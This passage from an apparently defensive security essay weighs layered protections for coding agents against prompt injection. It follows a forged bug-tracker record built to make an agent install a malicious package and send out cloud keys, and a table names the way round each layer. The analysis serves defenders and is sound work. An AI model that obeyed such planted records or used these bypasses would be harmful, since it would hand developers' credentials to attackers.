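*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined signed messages, sanitising, limited permissions and anomaly detection in a system of several agents. The attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Most of these layers cover different attack routes. For example, signatures protect messages between agents, and the sanitiser checks what tools return. Combining such layers can lower the overall success rate just by leaving fewer routes open, even if each route has only one good defence. The attacks that still succeeded included some with a structure new to the sanitiser.

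Adding layers can also make things worse. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that 39.0% of attacked runs ended in a successful attack or a tool call that changed something when four defences were running, compared with 31.0% for a two-defence combination. A call that changes something isn't necessarily harmful, but the result is a reason not to assume that four layers are safer than two.

Layers can interfere with each other. If the shop encodes the message in base64 before a classifier reads it, the classifier may find nothing suspicious. If a sanitiser rewrites datamarked text, the markers may disappear. The shop therefore has to plan the order in which the layers run and test the complete set of layers together.

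### Tenet's agent-jackstop

Tenet responded to the Sentry attack with agent-jackstop, a small set of layered defences. Hackread describes it as a free tool that hardens Cursor and Claude Code against instructions in untrusted data. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) gives a fuller account, but it appears on Forkast, a site that seems to use AI writers, so the details are worth checking against Tenet's files.

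According to Callahan, the main control is an egress allowlist, which blocks outbound connections to any destination not on the list. It would stop both the download of the attacker's package and the connection that sends the keys out. The configurations also require approval for every command, prevent commands from reading folders such as `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`, and instruct the agent to treat tool output as untrusted data. A company can install these configurations as managed settings.

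That order of priorities is sensible because the main control doesn't depend on the payload's wording. The instruction to the agent is the weakest part, as Tenet's own research showed. Requiring approval for every command would also produce many prompts. Neither article gives test results for the tool. An organisation that already has a sandbox, a network allowlist and rules on credential files would gain little from installing it, because the tool would mostly duplicate them.

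### The forged record and every layer

The table follows SHOP-4127 through all the defences, roughly in the order in which they act.

| Layer | What it changes | What would defeat it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping | Removes the message and the context keys | Another route to the full record, such as the command line | False values, such as the wrong file |
| Sanitising, if the message has to stay | Deletes instructions addressed to an AI system | Advice that seems to address a developer | Whatever the sanitiser missed |
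| Prompt label | Makes the agent less likely to propose the command | Advice that fits the repair | The full payload, in the context window |
| Integrity label | Blocks shell commands once the agent has read the record | A tracker labelled as trusted, or a developer who approves an exception | Any harm the policy permits |
| Deny rules | Refuse `npx` and ask about `npm install` | The same command in another form, or a careless approval | Harmful code in a permitted command, such as the tests |
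| Sandbox and egress control | Stop the download, the reading of key files and the connection | A permitted address that accepts uploads, or a program exempt from the sandbox | Keys in environment variables, and changes to the project folder |
| Audit log | Links the command to the forged report | Missing arguments, or a log that the package can edit | The theft itself |
| Sequence rules and anomaly model | Raise an alarm when a program opens a key file and contacts a new address | A key taken from an environment variable | The time between the theft and the response |
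| Canary credentials | Reveal the theft when the thief tries a fake key | A thief who can tell which key is real | Any use of a real key before the alarm |

If every layer works, the attack ends in the first row, because the advice never reaches the agent. The other layers matter when something goes wrong. Suppose a new developer connects to the vendor's MCP server instead of the shop's, so the agent receives the whole record without a label. If the host labels data from unknown servers as untrusted, it still blocks the command. Otherwise, the deny rules may catch it. Even if the developer approves the command, the download fails because the shop's package server has no copy of the package. The theft can succeed only if somebody has also allowed the public registry or turned off the sandbox.

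The shop doesn't need every row. Sanitising adds nothing if the filter has already dropped the message, and a prompt label adds little if only a date, a count and some checked names remain.

Stripping also makes the integrity label less restrictive for the developer. When the agent has read only values that software has checked against the shop's own lists, the host can reasonably let it run the tests, as FIDES does with yes-or-no answers. If the agent later asks for the full message, the host marks the context as untrusted and applies stricter rules from then on. The developer therefore works under those rules only on the harder bugs.

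### The cost of the whole stack

Task completion rates multiply across layers in the same way as pass rates. If each of four layers makes the agent fail 5% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, the agent still completes 0.95⁴, or about 81%. This again assumes that the layers act independently. If they tend to make the agent fail the same tasks, it completes more than 81%. Real filters can cause many more failures, as did the pair that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested. In the shop's case, most of the lost information is the error message.

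Interruptions also add up, even at a low rate. LivePI's defence interrupted 1% of tool calls, which would mean 40 interruptions a day for 100 daily tasks with 40 calls each. The rate would probably be higher for a coding agent, because the rules treat shell and network commands as sensitive.

The delay depends on how the checking is done. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signing and sanitising added 15 milliseconds per message, or 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages. Checking with a language model is much slower. If the model took two seconds per tool result, a task with 40 results would take 80 seconds longer.

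*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests avoiding most of that overhead by cleaning only the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successful attacks in one of its experiments occurred. This seems unwise as a general rule. Later payloads did worse partly because agents often finished before reading them, and an attacker who knew that only the first result was cleaned would target the second.

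Upkeep is the easiest burden to overlook. Someone at the shop has to maintain the list of permitted fields, the record of who can write to each source, the package server, the network allowlist, the detection rules and the canary keys. Updates to the agent or to MCP can change how any of these behave. A small team may do better with three layers it tests every month than with nine it hasn't checked since installing them.

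### Security or false confidence

*DefenseComposer* notes that both OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommend layered defences for software built on language models. One good reason is that many attackers simply copy a payload that worked elsewhere, and even a basic filter may stop it. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful against such attacks. Layers also limit damage and give defenders more chances to notice that something is wrong.

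However, a long list of layers can make a system look safer than it is. Operators may multiply attack success rates that came from separate tests, or trust a near-zero rate that nobody has tried hard to raise. *DefenseComposer* adds that a stack can achieve a low attack success rate by breaking the agent, for example by removing information that the task needs. More seriously, an operator who believes the 1.2% figure may give the agent a production key that it would never have had without the stack.

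The objection is strongest against stacks made up of layers that judge text, because an attacker can search for one payload that beats a label, a classifier and a model judge together. It is much weaker against a stack that also limits what the agent's processes can read and where they can connect. The shop can find out which kind it has by assuming that every layer that depends on a model's or a person's judgement has failed, then listing what the attacker could still do. The sandbox and the package server would keep the attacker from getting the cloud key, but the attacker could still have the agent write bad code into the project.

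The shop should then test that list. It could run the same hundred forged reports, with a harmless package, against each layer alone and against the whole stack, and record which reports get past which layer. Whoever writes the reports should know exactly how the defences work. The shop should also run fifty ordinary bug fixes through the same stack, because blocking attacks is of little use if the agent can no longer fix bugs in the shopping cart.
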